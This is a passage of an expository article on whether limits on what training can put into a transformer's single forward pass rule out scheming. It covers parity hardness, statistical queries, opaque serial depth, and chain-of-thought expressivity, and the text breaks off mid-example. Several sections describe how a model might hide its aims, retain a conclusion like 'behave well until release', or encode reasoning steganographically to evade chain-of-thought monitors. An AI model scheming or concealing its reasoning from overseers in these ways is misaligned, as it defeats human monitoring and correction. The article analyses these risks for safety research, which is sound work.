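# Chain-of-thought and tool use as ways around limits on what language models can learn internally

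## What learning-hardness results say, and the safety argument built on them

A learning-hardness result is a proof, or strong evidence, that a given kind of training cannot efficiently find the functions in some class. Learning theorists have proved such results since the 1990s, and several apply to neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method that produces today's language models. These results appear useful for AI safety because, if a dangerous behaviour depended on a function that training cannot find, developers could rule the behaviour out in advance, without having to catch it in tests. However, a language model no longer has to work everything out internally. It can write down intermediate steps and read them back, run a program, or look up notes it stored earlier, and one of these methods may let it easily compute a function that training could not put into the network.

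### What a network can compute and what training finds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each position in the text can draw information from other positions. The network produces each token in one run, called a forward pass, which goes through a fixed number of layers however hard the question is. To write a paragraph, the software around the model adds each new token to the text and runs the network again.

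The network's computation depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in each layer. Gradient descent sets these weights. It starts from random values and measures the network's error, called the loss, on a set of examples. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. In practice, developers estimate each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

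Expressivity concerns which functions some setting of the weights can compute, while learnability concerns which functions a training procedure can find with feasible data and computing time. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the right weights may exist and training may still never reach them. Their main example is parity, which is also the example used in most work on the subject.

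### Why parity defeats the gradient

A parity function is defined by a subset $S$ of the positions in a string of $d$ bits. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if $S = \{1, 3, 4\}$, the string 10110 has ones at all three positions, so the output is 1. The learner, which isn't given $S$, sees random strings with their correct outputs and has to predict the output for new strings, which in effect means finding $S$.

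Small networks can compute parity. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives weights for a one-hidden-layer network with only $|S|+1$ hidden units. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer for it by hand. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), however, their construction relies on design choices that standard gradient training cannot use.

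Finding the weights is harder, because a nearly correct guess scores no better than an entirely wrong one. Suppose the correct positions are $\{1, 3, 4\}$ and the learner guesses $\{1, 3\}$. The guess gives the wrong answer exactly when bit 4 is 1, which happens half the time, so it scores 50%. The guess $\{2, 5\}$, which has no correct positions, also scores 50%. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that any two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so accuracy gives no feedback about which positions in a guess are correct until all of them are.

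Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient itself. They hold the weights fixed, vary the hidden subset, and ask how far the gradient moves. If it hardly moves, it carries hardly any information about the subset. For the squared loss the calculation is short. Write $p_w(x)$ for the network's output and $h(x) = \pm 1$ for the correct label. Then

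$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)].$$

Only the last term depends on the target $h$. It is the correlation between $h$ and the response of the network's output to changes in its weights, a function that is the same for every target. If $G$ is the typical size of this response, its squared correlations with all $2^d$ possible parities sum to at most $G^2$, because the parities are mutually uncorrelated. The variance of the gradient across the possible targets is therefore at most $G^2/2^d$.

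For $d = 30$, the denominator is about 1.07 billion. The part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset has a typical size of at most $G/32{,}768$, and detecting it takes on the order of a billion random examples. Each additional bit doubles that number. Depth and width affect the calculation only through $G$, so using a larger network does not solve the problem. In the accompanying experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units, which is easily enough to express any parity. At around $d = 30$, it did no better than chance within a reasonable time.

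In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study a simplified class of models that can express parity. They prove that, under a condition on the size of the weights, every local minimum (a point where every small change makes things worse) is a best solution. This gives reason to doubt that training gets stuck in a bad local minimum. In these models, parity creates a very flat region around the half-learned solution, and the region gets flatter as the number of bits grows.

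### Statistical queries and sparse parities

The general theory behind the gradient bound is the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) sets out the definitions. A learner in this model submits queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query consists of a function $q$ of an example and its label, together with a tolerance $\tau$, and the learner gets back some number within $\tau$ of the average of $q$ over the data. A gradient is also an average over the data, so gradient descent with limited precision is a learner of this kind.

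The number of queries needed to learn a class of functions depends on its statistical query dimension, which is roughly the number $N$ of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class. With tolerance $\tau$, a learner needs at least $(N\tau^2 - 1)/2$ queries. For parities on $d$ bits, $N = 2^d$. At a tolerance of 0.01, the minimum is about 54,000 queries for 30 bits, which is manageable, but more than $10^{25}$ for 100 bits.

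Parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every algorithm. Each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in the unknown subset, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, recovers the subset from roughly $d$ examples. Elimination combines individual examples, whereas a gradient averages them. Elimination also fails if some labels are wrong at random. This version is known as learning parity with noise, and Reyzin reports that it is widely believed to have no efficient algorithm. An outside program can therefore help with a function that is hard only for gradient descent, but is of little use for one that no known algorithm can learn efficiently.

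Parity also becomes easier when few bits matter. If $k$ bits of a string of length $n$ are relevant, there are only about $n^k$ candidate subsets. A statistical query learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries, although about $k \log n$ examples contain enough information to identify the subset. For $n = 1000$ and $k = 10$, something like a hundred examples would be enough to identify the subset, but the learner would need about $10^{30}$ queries. When $k$ is small, the number of queries is manageable. Barak and colleagues used SGD to train networks of many designs on strings of up to 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits. At the best learning rate, every design solved every size within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials.

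In their training runs, the error stays near chance for most of the run and then falls suddenly, while other measurements of the network show steady progress throughout. A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence that the network will never learn the function.

### From a hidden subset to a particular function

A safety claim has to be about a particular function, so a bound over a large class of possible targets is an awkward basis for one. Shoshani and Shamir identify two gaps in the statistical query bounds. The bounds let an adversary choose the error in each answer, but real training noise isn't adversarial. They are also worst-case bounds, which show that for every learner some parity is hard but leave open whether a particular parity is. The parity of all $d$ bits has no hidden subset of bits to find, yet networks fail to learn it too.

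A symmetry argument closes part of the gap. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) observe in *On the non-universality of deep learning* that ordinary networks start with random weights that favour no input position. If training learns one function, it must therefore also learn every version of that function with the positions shuffled, so the one function is as hard to learn as the whole family. They use this to show that noisy gradient descent can train a fully connected network to do noticeably better than chance on a function of $d$ bits if and only if the function correlates with the parity of a few bits or of all but a few. Adding layers does not make other functions learnable in this sense.

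The words "all but a few" mark the limit of the symmetry argument. Shuffling the positions of the full parity gives back the same function, so it doesn't produce the family of functions the argument needs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà could even do slightly better than chance on such parities, using an unusual activation function and specially chosen starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir treat the standard case, a one-hidden-layer network with common ReLU units and random Gaussian weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. They show that the gradient is exponentially small in $|S|$ at almost every setting of the weights, so the noise swamps it and the weights move at random. Unless the size of the network or the number of steps is exponential in $|S|$, the result stays within $\exp(-|S|/18)$ of a useless predictor with high probability. This holds for each sufficiently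 large parity individually.

The constants in that theorem are loose. It requires $|S|$ to be at least 72 times a logarithm of the network's size and other settings, which ordinarily means hundreds of bits. In experiments, training already fails at around 30. The theorem also covers only one simple architecture and a simplified loss, and Shoshani and Shamir leave SGD as an open problem.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) comes closer to the setting of language models. It considers any differentiable model that must go from the bits to the answer with no intermediate steps. An earlier theorem, which the paper restates, shows that such a model still has an error rate exponentially close to one half after any polynomial number of approximate gradients, assuming the gradients have polynomial size and each contains a small, unfavourably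 chosen error. The paper extends this result from the average over all possible data to a finite training set, for subsets that make up a fixed share of the input. The model must process each example separately, because if it could compare examples, it could carry out something like Gaussian elimination.

Experiments on transformers agree with the theory about parity but complicate it in other cases. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on a range of tasks, using strings of 8 to 256 bits and up to 65,536 examples. On parity, the networks could not fit even their training data, which suggests that the obstacle lies in training rather than in what transformers can express. They also tested five large pretrained models on parity with written reasoning switched off, and none solved it at 128 bits. The small transformers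 did succeed on parities of a few fixed positions.

Kövér and colleagues offer an explanation for the failure. Flipping any bit of the input flips the parity, but they prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has some long inputs on which no single flip changes the output. The weights that compute parity therefore fill a vanishing part of the space of all weights. But the same theorem covers the function that returns the first bit of the string, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. In this literature, "provably unlearnable" can therefore mean unlearnable for sufficiently long inputs, with no indication of how long.

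### How far the theorems reach

A larger caveat is that SGD on a suitably built network can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. The network's starting weights are not random and do not depend on the function to be learned. They are set so that SGD runs a general learning algorithm as it processes one example at a time. Such a network learns parity. This construction fails with full gradients or large batches, and noisy gradient descent cannot learn parities on any network of reasonable size.

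Nobody trains language models this way, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà stress that the construction, with its memory and computation modules, is far from networks that work in practice. The construction matters because it shows that the claim "gradient descent cannot learn $f$" is false for every $f$ that some efficient algorithm can learn. To be true, such a claim has to specify the architecture, the starting weights and how training uses its data.

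Lower bounds for SGD as developers use it are therefore scarce. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the missing step is to show that approximate averages are enough to reproduce the training algorithm's course. Without that step, a proof that those averages carry too little information does not constrain the algorithm. Furman and colleagues note that the classic parity bound applies to gradient descent on the full data, and that later work extends it to small batches under limits on precision and batch size. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use another route to show that if learning parity with noise is hard, then SGD on a standard fully connected network cannot learn the sum of its $\pm 1$ inputs modulo 8 from noisy examples in polynomial time.

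These results all concern artificial targets, mostly on uniformly random bits. Barak and colleagues point to work in which networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a more favourable distribution. Furman and colleagues go further and call worst-case results plainly unrealistic for practical deep learning, since networks do learn most of what people train them on. On this view, the hard part is identifying which property of real tasks makes them learnable. Until someone does, it is difficult to know whether networks can learn a new task.

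### The argument from hardness to safety

The safety argument is about deployed models and uses several more terms. *Chain-of-thought* is text that a model writes before its answer and can read as it generates each new token. A *tool* is a program outside the network, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, that the model calls and whose output it reads. An *agent system* consists of a model, the loop that runs it, its tools, any other models it works with, and its external memory, which is storage outside the weights that it can write to and later read. A model is *scheming* if it hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later. A proof that scheming is impossible is appealing because a model that schemes well would pass the tests meant to expose it.

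Let X be scheming or some other dangerous behaviour. The per-pass hardness argument then runs as follows.

1. To do X, the model has to compute some function $f$. For scheming, $f$ might be telling a test from real use, or planning a deception over many steps.
2. Training cannot put $f$ in the weights: no feasible amount of it produces a network that computes $f$ in one forward pass.
3. The model has no other way to compute $f$. **(Chain-of-thought and tools attack this premise.)**
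4. Therefore the model cannot do X.

The argument needs its third line because "training cannot put $f$ in the weights" does not by itself imply "the model cannot do X". For example, gradient descent does not find the parity of a hundred random bits, but a transformer can learn it when the training data includes the intermediate steps, and a one-line program can compute it once the relevant positions are known.

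One can argue that training cannot put $f$ in the weights either because no setting of the weights computes $f$ in one pass, or because such a setting exists but training fails to find it. The first argument is stronger, because if it holds, no change in the training data or procedure will help. If the second holds, a better choice of examples or a different architecture may succeed, as the results on sparse parities and favourable inputs suggest.

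The claim that X requires $f$ is also poorly supported. The theorems above are about functions such as parities and sums modulo 8, not about recognising a test or planning a deception. Applying them would require showing that the dangerous task contains a hard function. Even that might not be enough, since a model could do a good deal of harm with an approximation that works in common cases and fails in the worst ones.

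A separate argument holds that training gives a model no incentive to deceive. It concerns which behaviours training favours among those the model can learn, whereas the hardness argument concerns which behaviours the model can learn at all. Its proponents may argue that if a model's objective extends no further than the current training episode, the model gains nothing by behaving well now so that it can act differently after release. Their opponents reply that many different long-range objectives would produce good behaviour during training, so good behaviour is poor evidence about which objective a model has. Chain-of-thought and tools do not settle this dispute, because a model's ability to compute what scheming requires is separate from whether it has an objective that scheming would serve.

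## The view that limits on a single pass also limit hidden scheming

A defender of the per-pass hardness argument can accept that models write out steps and run programs. The third line of the argument, that the model has no other way to compute $f$, then weakens to the claim that every other way passes through text that people can read. The conclusion weakens too, ruling out only scheming that leaves no trace in the text. That would still help a developer who reads the text or has another model read it, because a monitor can catch a plan that the model has to write down.

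Limits on a single forward pass limit hidden scheming only if one pass is too short for the reasoning that scheming requires and the text between passes shows what the model is doing.

### The comparison with long multiplication

The usual argument that a single pass allows only limited computation starts from arithmetic. Multiplying longer numbers by hand takes more additions, but a transformer has the same number of layers for every input. Proponents infer that no transformer can multiply numbers of arbitrary length in one pass. They could point to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which did badly at multiplying two five-digit numbers when it had to answer immediately. By the same reasoning, a single pass could not divide long numbers or compute the results of arbitrary programs with loops.

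Training rewards multiplication directly, since a model that can multiply is better at predicting text that contains products. It does much less to encourage hidden planning. In one pass, the network would have to reason that deceiving the user now will let it take power later, that power will let it do what it wants, and that it should therefore choose a particular next word. Proponents find it implausible that training would teach a network to do this when it has failed to teach multiplication.

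They also warn against judging a single pass by what a model does over many. A model that writes at length can plan and multiply, but it does so by running the network hundreds of times and reading its own earlier output. An image-recognition network also learns about people and machines from its data, and nobody expects a single pass of it to contain a plot against its users. Critics reply that image networks lack the relevant skills and goals, whereas developers train language models to pursue goals. On their account, a scheming model would use the same goal-seeking machinery before and after release, and would behave well as long as that served its goal. It wouldn't need separate machinery that stays inactive until release.

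The multiplication example is weaker than it looks because it counts total additions. A transformer is limited in how many consecutive steps it can take, and many additions can happen at the same time. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1984 result that multiplication needs only logarithmic depth, which means that doubling the length of the numbers adds a roughly fixed number of consecutive steps. For two five-digit numbers, a network can compute all 25 products of single digits at once and then add them in pairs, which takes five rounds. A network with dozens of layers probably has room for that. If so, GPT-4 failed to learn a computation it had room for, and better training data might have fixed the problem.

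Planning is a better example for proponents of this view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions in which each action affects what happens next. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve the general planning problem, although an ordinary program can solve it efficiently. This suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the result is about solving every instance, and a short plan in a familiar situation may need very little depth.

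### How many steps a deception takes

Critics answer that the deceptive reasoning they worry about is short. The chain of thought that ended in "purple" has about six steps, none of which resembles long multiplication. Language models already seem to do this much reasoning in one pass. When a model continues a transcript in which one person deceives another, each word has to fit what the deceiver wants and what the victim believes. If a single pass were too shallow for deceptive reasoning, it would be hard to explain how the model predicts such text without first writing out the deceiver's plan.

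A single pass can also check many features of a situation in parallel, as long as no check depends on a long series of others. Someone who accepts this can still doubt that deception will develop, on the grounds that gradient descent builds a mechanism for deception only if it helps to predict the training data or earn reward.

A model may be able to decide to deceive in six steps, but carrying out the deception takes more. To plant a back door in a program, it has to write the back door, check that reviewers will miss it, and keep its explanations consistent if someone asks. These tasks vary with the circumstances and seem to need many more steps. The limit on a single pass is therefore more likely to constrain elaborate schemes than simple ones, such as leaving in a familiar type of bug whenever a certain cue appears.

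The model may not even need to repeat the reasoning. If it reached the conclusion a few times during training and retained it, it could then apply the conclusion with little computation, and the computation needed to reach it would be spread over a very long training run. The stored rule would be tiny compared with everything else a large network has learned, so a penalty on complexity would have trouble removing the rule without removing much of the rest.

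This reply also weakens the related hope that a preference for fast computation (a speed prior) would select against deception. The Alignment Forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* explains that a deceptive model has to keep track of its developers' goal as well as its own while it does the task, so a sharp penalty on computing time might discourage the extra thinking. The post counters that, with large models and varied tasks, both speed and simplicity favour networks that run a learning process of their own, and these networks might be deceptive. A network that has stored the conclusion also does less of the extra thinking that the penalty would discourage.

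It is less clear how gradient descent would store the conclusion, because only the weights carry over from one training example to the next, not the model's thoughts. The suggested mechanism is that a pass happens to use deceptive reasoning, the reasoning improves the prediction, and the update strengthens it. But the reasoning has to fit into a single pass before training can strengthen it, so the depth limit still applies at the start.

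Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, might get around this. A model could reach the conclusion in writing over many passes, and training could then turn the resulting behaviour into a habit.

### Whether the text would show the plan

A model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of computation up to about 1,000 times as long as one pass allows, because each new token can depend on all the computation that produced the earlier ones. The network can also reuse internal results from earlier positions, but only in higher layers than those that produced them, so this doesn't lengthen the chain. To send a result from the last layer back to the first, an ordinary transformer has to put it into a token, which people can read.

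Proponents of the view compare the model to an adult trying to deceive a five-year-old, which is normally easy but would be extremely hard if the child could read all the adult's thoughts from the beginning. A language model could try to hide information from its readers in its choice of words (steganography). To do so deliberately, it would first have to realise that it had something to hide and then invent a code. If that takes more steps than fit into one pass, the model would have to start working on the code in plain text, where a monitor could see it.

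This argument is strongest for models trained only to predict human writing. Very little of that writing contains reasoning in a code that determined readers could not decipher. Prediction training also doesn't reward a model for inventing its own code. During training, the network receives the real text at each position regardless of what it predicted, so a signal hidden in its output would never reach its later passes.

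Reinforcement learning changes this, because the model then reads its own output and training strengthens whatever raises the score. A code could develop without any planning. Suppose human raters prefer short, correct answers, and a model finds two possible results about equally likely. By chance, the word "a" earlier in its answer makes it slightly more likely to pick the smaller result, and "an" the larger. Each time this leads to a correct answer, training strengthens both the choice of word and its effect. Commas and phrases could acquire meanings in the same way, until an ordinary-looking preamble carried the intermediate results of a calculation. This is a thought experiment, but no step requires long reasoning in a single pass, so a limit on depth would not prevent it. Later models could also learn the code if such text entered their training data.

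Even so, written reasoning has made models easier to follow. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* recounts that each GPT model was more capable and harder to understand than the last, until developers found that models could also improve by thinking for longer. This put the models' reasoning into words almost by accident.

*But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives reasons to doubt that written reasoning will keep revealing scheming. More capable systems may develop styles of note-taking that people cannot decode, much as scientists in the year 1100 could not have decoded Einstein's notes. A system might also reason abstractly about which solution is most efficient by some measure, and choose one that involves lying to its operators, without ever using the word "lie". A monitor looking for signs of deception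 might then find none, even if it could read every word.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn the argument about single passes into a quantity that can be calculated, called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without going through a step that people can read.

Counting layers would be a crude way to measure this, since it is unclear what counts as a layer. For example, normalisation, in which a network repeatedly rescales its internal numbers, could be treated as a layer or as part of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires. In their version, a gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number,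 provided the function is smooth or made of smooth pieces. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so the depth corresponds to the time the calculation would take with unlimited processors.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the function $f_\theta$,

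$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P),$$

where $P$ is a path through the circuit $C$, and $C$ ranges over circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. The limit on size is there to exclude lookup tables. A table listing the right output for every possible input would make a fairly shallow circuit, but an impossibly large one.

To define opaque serial depth, one marks certain points in the computation as readable. In an ordinary language model, these are all the tokens, including those in the chain-of-thought. For each readable point $u$, let $f_\theta^u$ be the function that computes $u$ from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest value of $\text{Depth}(f_\theta^u)$ over all readable points. In effect, the count restarts with every token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning may do a very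 long computation in total while its opaque depth stays close to that of one pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the network's own calculation as that circuit. They assign a depth of 1 to each simple operation and $\log_2 n$, rounded up, to a sum of $n$ numbers, because adding the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes that many rounds.

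Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (depth 1). This adds 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies a ReLU (1). This adds 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2). This adds 3.

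The upper bound on the depth is therefore 9.

They did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights. The smallest model they analysed has about a billion weights and 26 layers. In 22 of these layers, each position can draw on only the last 512 tokens, and each layer has a depth of 169. In the other four, each position can draw on all the preceding text, and each layer has a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. Reading in a token and producing the output add 48. The total is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, or 4,490 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. For the largest model, with 27 billion weights and 62 layers, the bound is 11,662 at 128,000 tokens. Most of the bound comes from the number of layers. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 for the small model and 20 for the large one.

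Calculating these bounds by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit. They applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. This model used 11 billion of its 91 billion weights per token and had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less opaque depth. But their model also had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

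### How depth grows in other designs

The differences between architectures are much larger than those between Gemma models. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $T_{cot}$ the number of reasoning steps, and $D$ the number of values the network holds for each position. $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
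|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | $O(L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Model with persistent opaque memory | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |
| Text diffusion model | Depth of one run of the network |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next. A computation can therefore continue through the whole text without appearing in it, and its depth grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $\log T$.

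In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final internal values back in as its next input, without choosing a word. If people can't interpret those values, every reasoning step adds the depth of a full pass to the computation they can't read. With 1,000 steps, a network as deep as the smallest Gemma 3 would have a bound of about 4.5 million on that hidden depth.

Persistent memory has the greatest effect if it stores internal values. The model can read what it stored in an earlier session, compute further and write the result back, so the hidden computation behind a stored item can grow without limit. A memory that people can read does not increase opaque depth.

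A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises the draft repeatedly. If each draft counts as readable, the opaque depth is that of a single revision. But a readable draft need not explain the computation that produced it. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader learns that the answer changed but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture this.

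The results also depend heavily on which points one marks as readable, and there is no exact test for readability. One can check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. One can also replace the text with a paraphrase and see whether the model's performance falls, which would suggest that the original wording carried extra information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the written reasoning of current models to remain readable, because learning from human text has so far shaped it more than reinforcement learning has. They cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, in which models that needed chain-of-thought to do a task struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

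But they warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this. They also accept that transformers are capable of undetectable steganography and expect that deliberate training would eventually produce it. Such a model's tokens would no longer count as readable, so its opaque depth would grow with the number of tokens it wrote, as in latent reasoning.

### From a depth bound to a claim about behaviour

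An upper bound on depth can only show what a model cannot do in a single pass. If a task needed more than 11,662 consecutive operations, the largest Gemma 3 could not do it between one token and the next, but nobody has shown that scheming, or any part of it, needs that many. The planning result does not show this either, because it rests on unproved conjectures and describes how difficulty grows without giving a number for any particular plan.

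The figure of 11,662 counts gates, while the deceptive argument's six steps are steps of reasoning, so comparing the two does not show that a pass has ample room. A gate may only add two numbers, whereas a step in an argument might take one or more whole layers. The bound of 4,490 also counts gates rather than steps of reasoning, and in the smallest Gemma 3, normalisation accounts for 82 of the 169 gates on the longest path through a typical layer.

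The calculated bound also depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for a Gemma model with random weights, the trained model, and a copy trained to deceive. It limits the computations the network can express, but those it learns in training may be much shallower. Tests of what models can solve without writing any steps are more direct evidence of what they have learned.

Depth bounds exclude the computation that went into the weights. Training is a long series of updates, each building on the last, so the weights can hold the result of a far longer computation than any single pass. In this way they are like the persistent opaque memory that has no bound. A model that had learned the conclusion "behave well until release" during training would need very little depth to act on it. The reply about remembered conclusions is therefore more damaging than the reply about six steps, because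 it would apply even if every pass were too shallow to derive the conclusion.

The bound is more useful against long reasoning about a new situation, where training has not already stored the answer. If such reasoning needs more depth than one pass provides, some of it has to go through tokens, and a monitor may see it if the tokens remain readable. Developers can also use the bound to compare architectures before training them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend designs that can reason at length overall but have little opaque depth, which is a reason to be wary of recurrence, latent reasoning and memories that store internal values.

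## The view that written steps remove the limit

Proponents of the opposing view reject the third line of the per-pass hardness argument, that the model has no other way to compute $f$, because written steps allow a long computation even though each pass is short. They rely on expressivity theorems, which show that a transformer with enough written steps can compute anything an ordinary program can compute in a reasonable time.

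### The classes of problems

The theorems compare transformers with standard classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them must grow with the length $n$ of the input. Several of these classes limit a circuit's depth or its size (the number of gates). "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
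|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Parity; multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | Circuits of polynomial size with at most two inputs per gate, whose depth may grow like $\log n$ | Tracking five cups through $n$ swaps |
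| L | Programs whose working memory grows like $\log n$ | Following a trail in which each point leads to one other |
| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial | Working out the output of a given circuit |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size and any depth, with a separate circuit for each input length | Everything in P |

Each class contains the ones above it, but it is much harder to prove that a class is strictly larger than the one before. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), Kolaitis and Sengupta note that AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than L, or even smaller than P.

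### Why one pass stays within TC⁰

A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided its internal numbers have at most about $\log n$ bits. The proof converts each layer into part of a circuit. Most of a layer's computation is arithmetic on short numbers at a single position, which a small circuit can do. Attention is harder because it averages information from up to $n$ positions.

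Adding $n$ numbers with two-input gates takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted it for opaque serial depth. But majority gates take any number of inputs and can be used to count how many inputs are 1, so a fixed number of levels of these gates can add $n$ short numbers. If one layer becomes a circuit of depth $c$, then $L$ layers become a circuit of depth $cL$, and a longer text makes this circuit wider but no deeper.

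The result depends on how one models rounding. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 16. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the limit falls from TC⁰ to AC⁰ on that assumption. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so whether a single pass can compute it for inputs of any length depends on the assumption. Tracking cups is a better test case because it is outside AC⁰ and, most complexity theorists believe, outside TC⁰ too.

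### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time, $n$ times. The problem is to give the final order. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is NC¹-complete, which means that it is in NC¹ and that very shallow circuits can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it. If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it for every $n$, then TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

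Rearrangements of four or fewer objects break down into simpler operations that counting can handle, so majority gates are enough for them. Five is the smallest number of objects for which rearrangements don't break down this way.

Writing one line per swap makes the problem easy:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap positions 1 and 3: C B A D E
- Swap positions 3 and 5: C B E D A
- Swap positions 2 and 5: C A E D B
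- Swap positions 1 and 2: A C E D B

To write a new line, the model needs only the previous line and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. Each line takes the same amount of work, however many swaps came before it.

Without written lines, the best general method is to combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. A transformer with dozens of layers might therefore have enough depth for any list it is given in practice. The theorem guarantees only that a fixed network fails once the list is long enough.

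In experiments, networks fail much earlier. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object problem, allowing each move to rearrange all five objects. When the networks had to answer immediately, they mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. When the intermediate orders were written out, even shallow networks solved the problem. Because written steps also give a network more information during training, Li and colleagues added a control in which the network had to predict the intermediate orders but could not read them back. On the five-object task, this extra training was not a substitute for the written steps.

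*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on a closely related problem with 60 possible answers. Networks that wrote the running result after every move reached 100.0% accuracy at every length up to 128 moves. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

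They also measured how many moves the networks could follow in a single pass, without writing steps. Networks with two layers managed about 8 moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. If the networks had learned to combine moves in pairs, doubling the layers should have roughly squared the number of moves, but each doubling increased it less than fourfold. Depth did limit these networks, but they seem to have used it less efficiently than the architecture allows.

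### How a transformer can imitate any program

Tracking cups requires remembering only which of 120 orders they are in. A general program can store and retrieve any amount of information, so it is less obvious that a transformer could imitate one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how it could, using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head.

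The transformer writes one token per machine step. It does not copy out the tape, which would take too many tokens. Each token records only the changes: the new state, the symbol written and the head's movement. For example, suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the model has written three tokens:

1. Write 1, move right.
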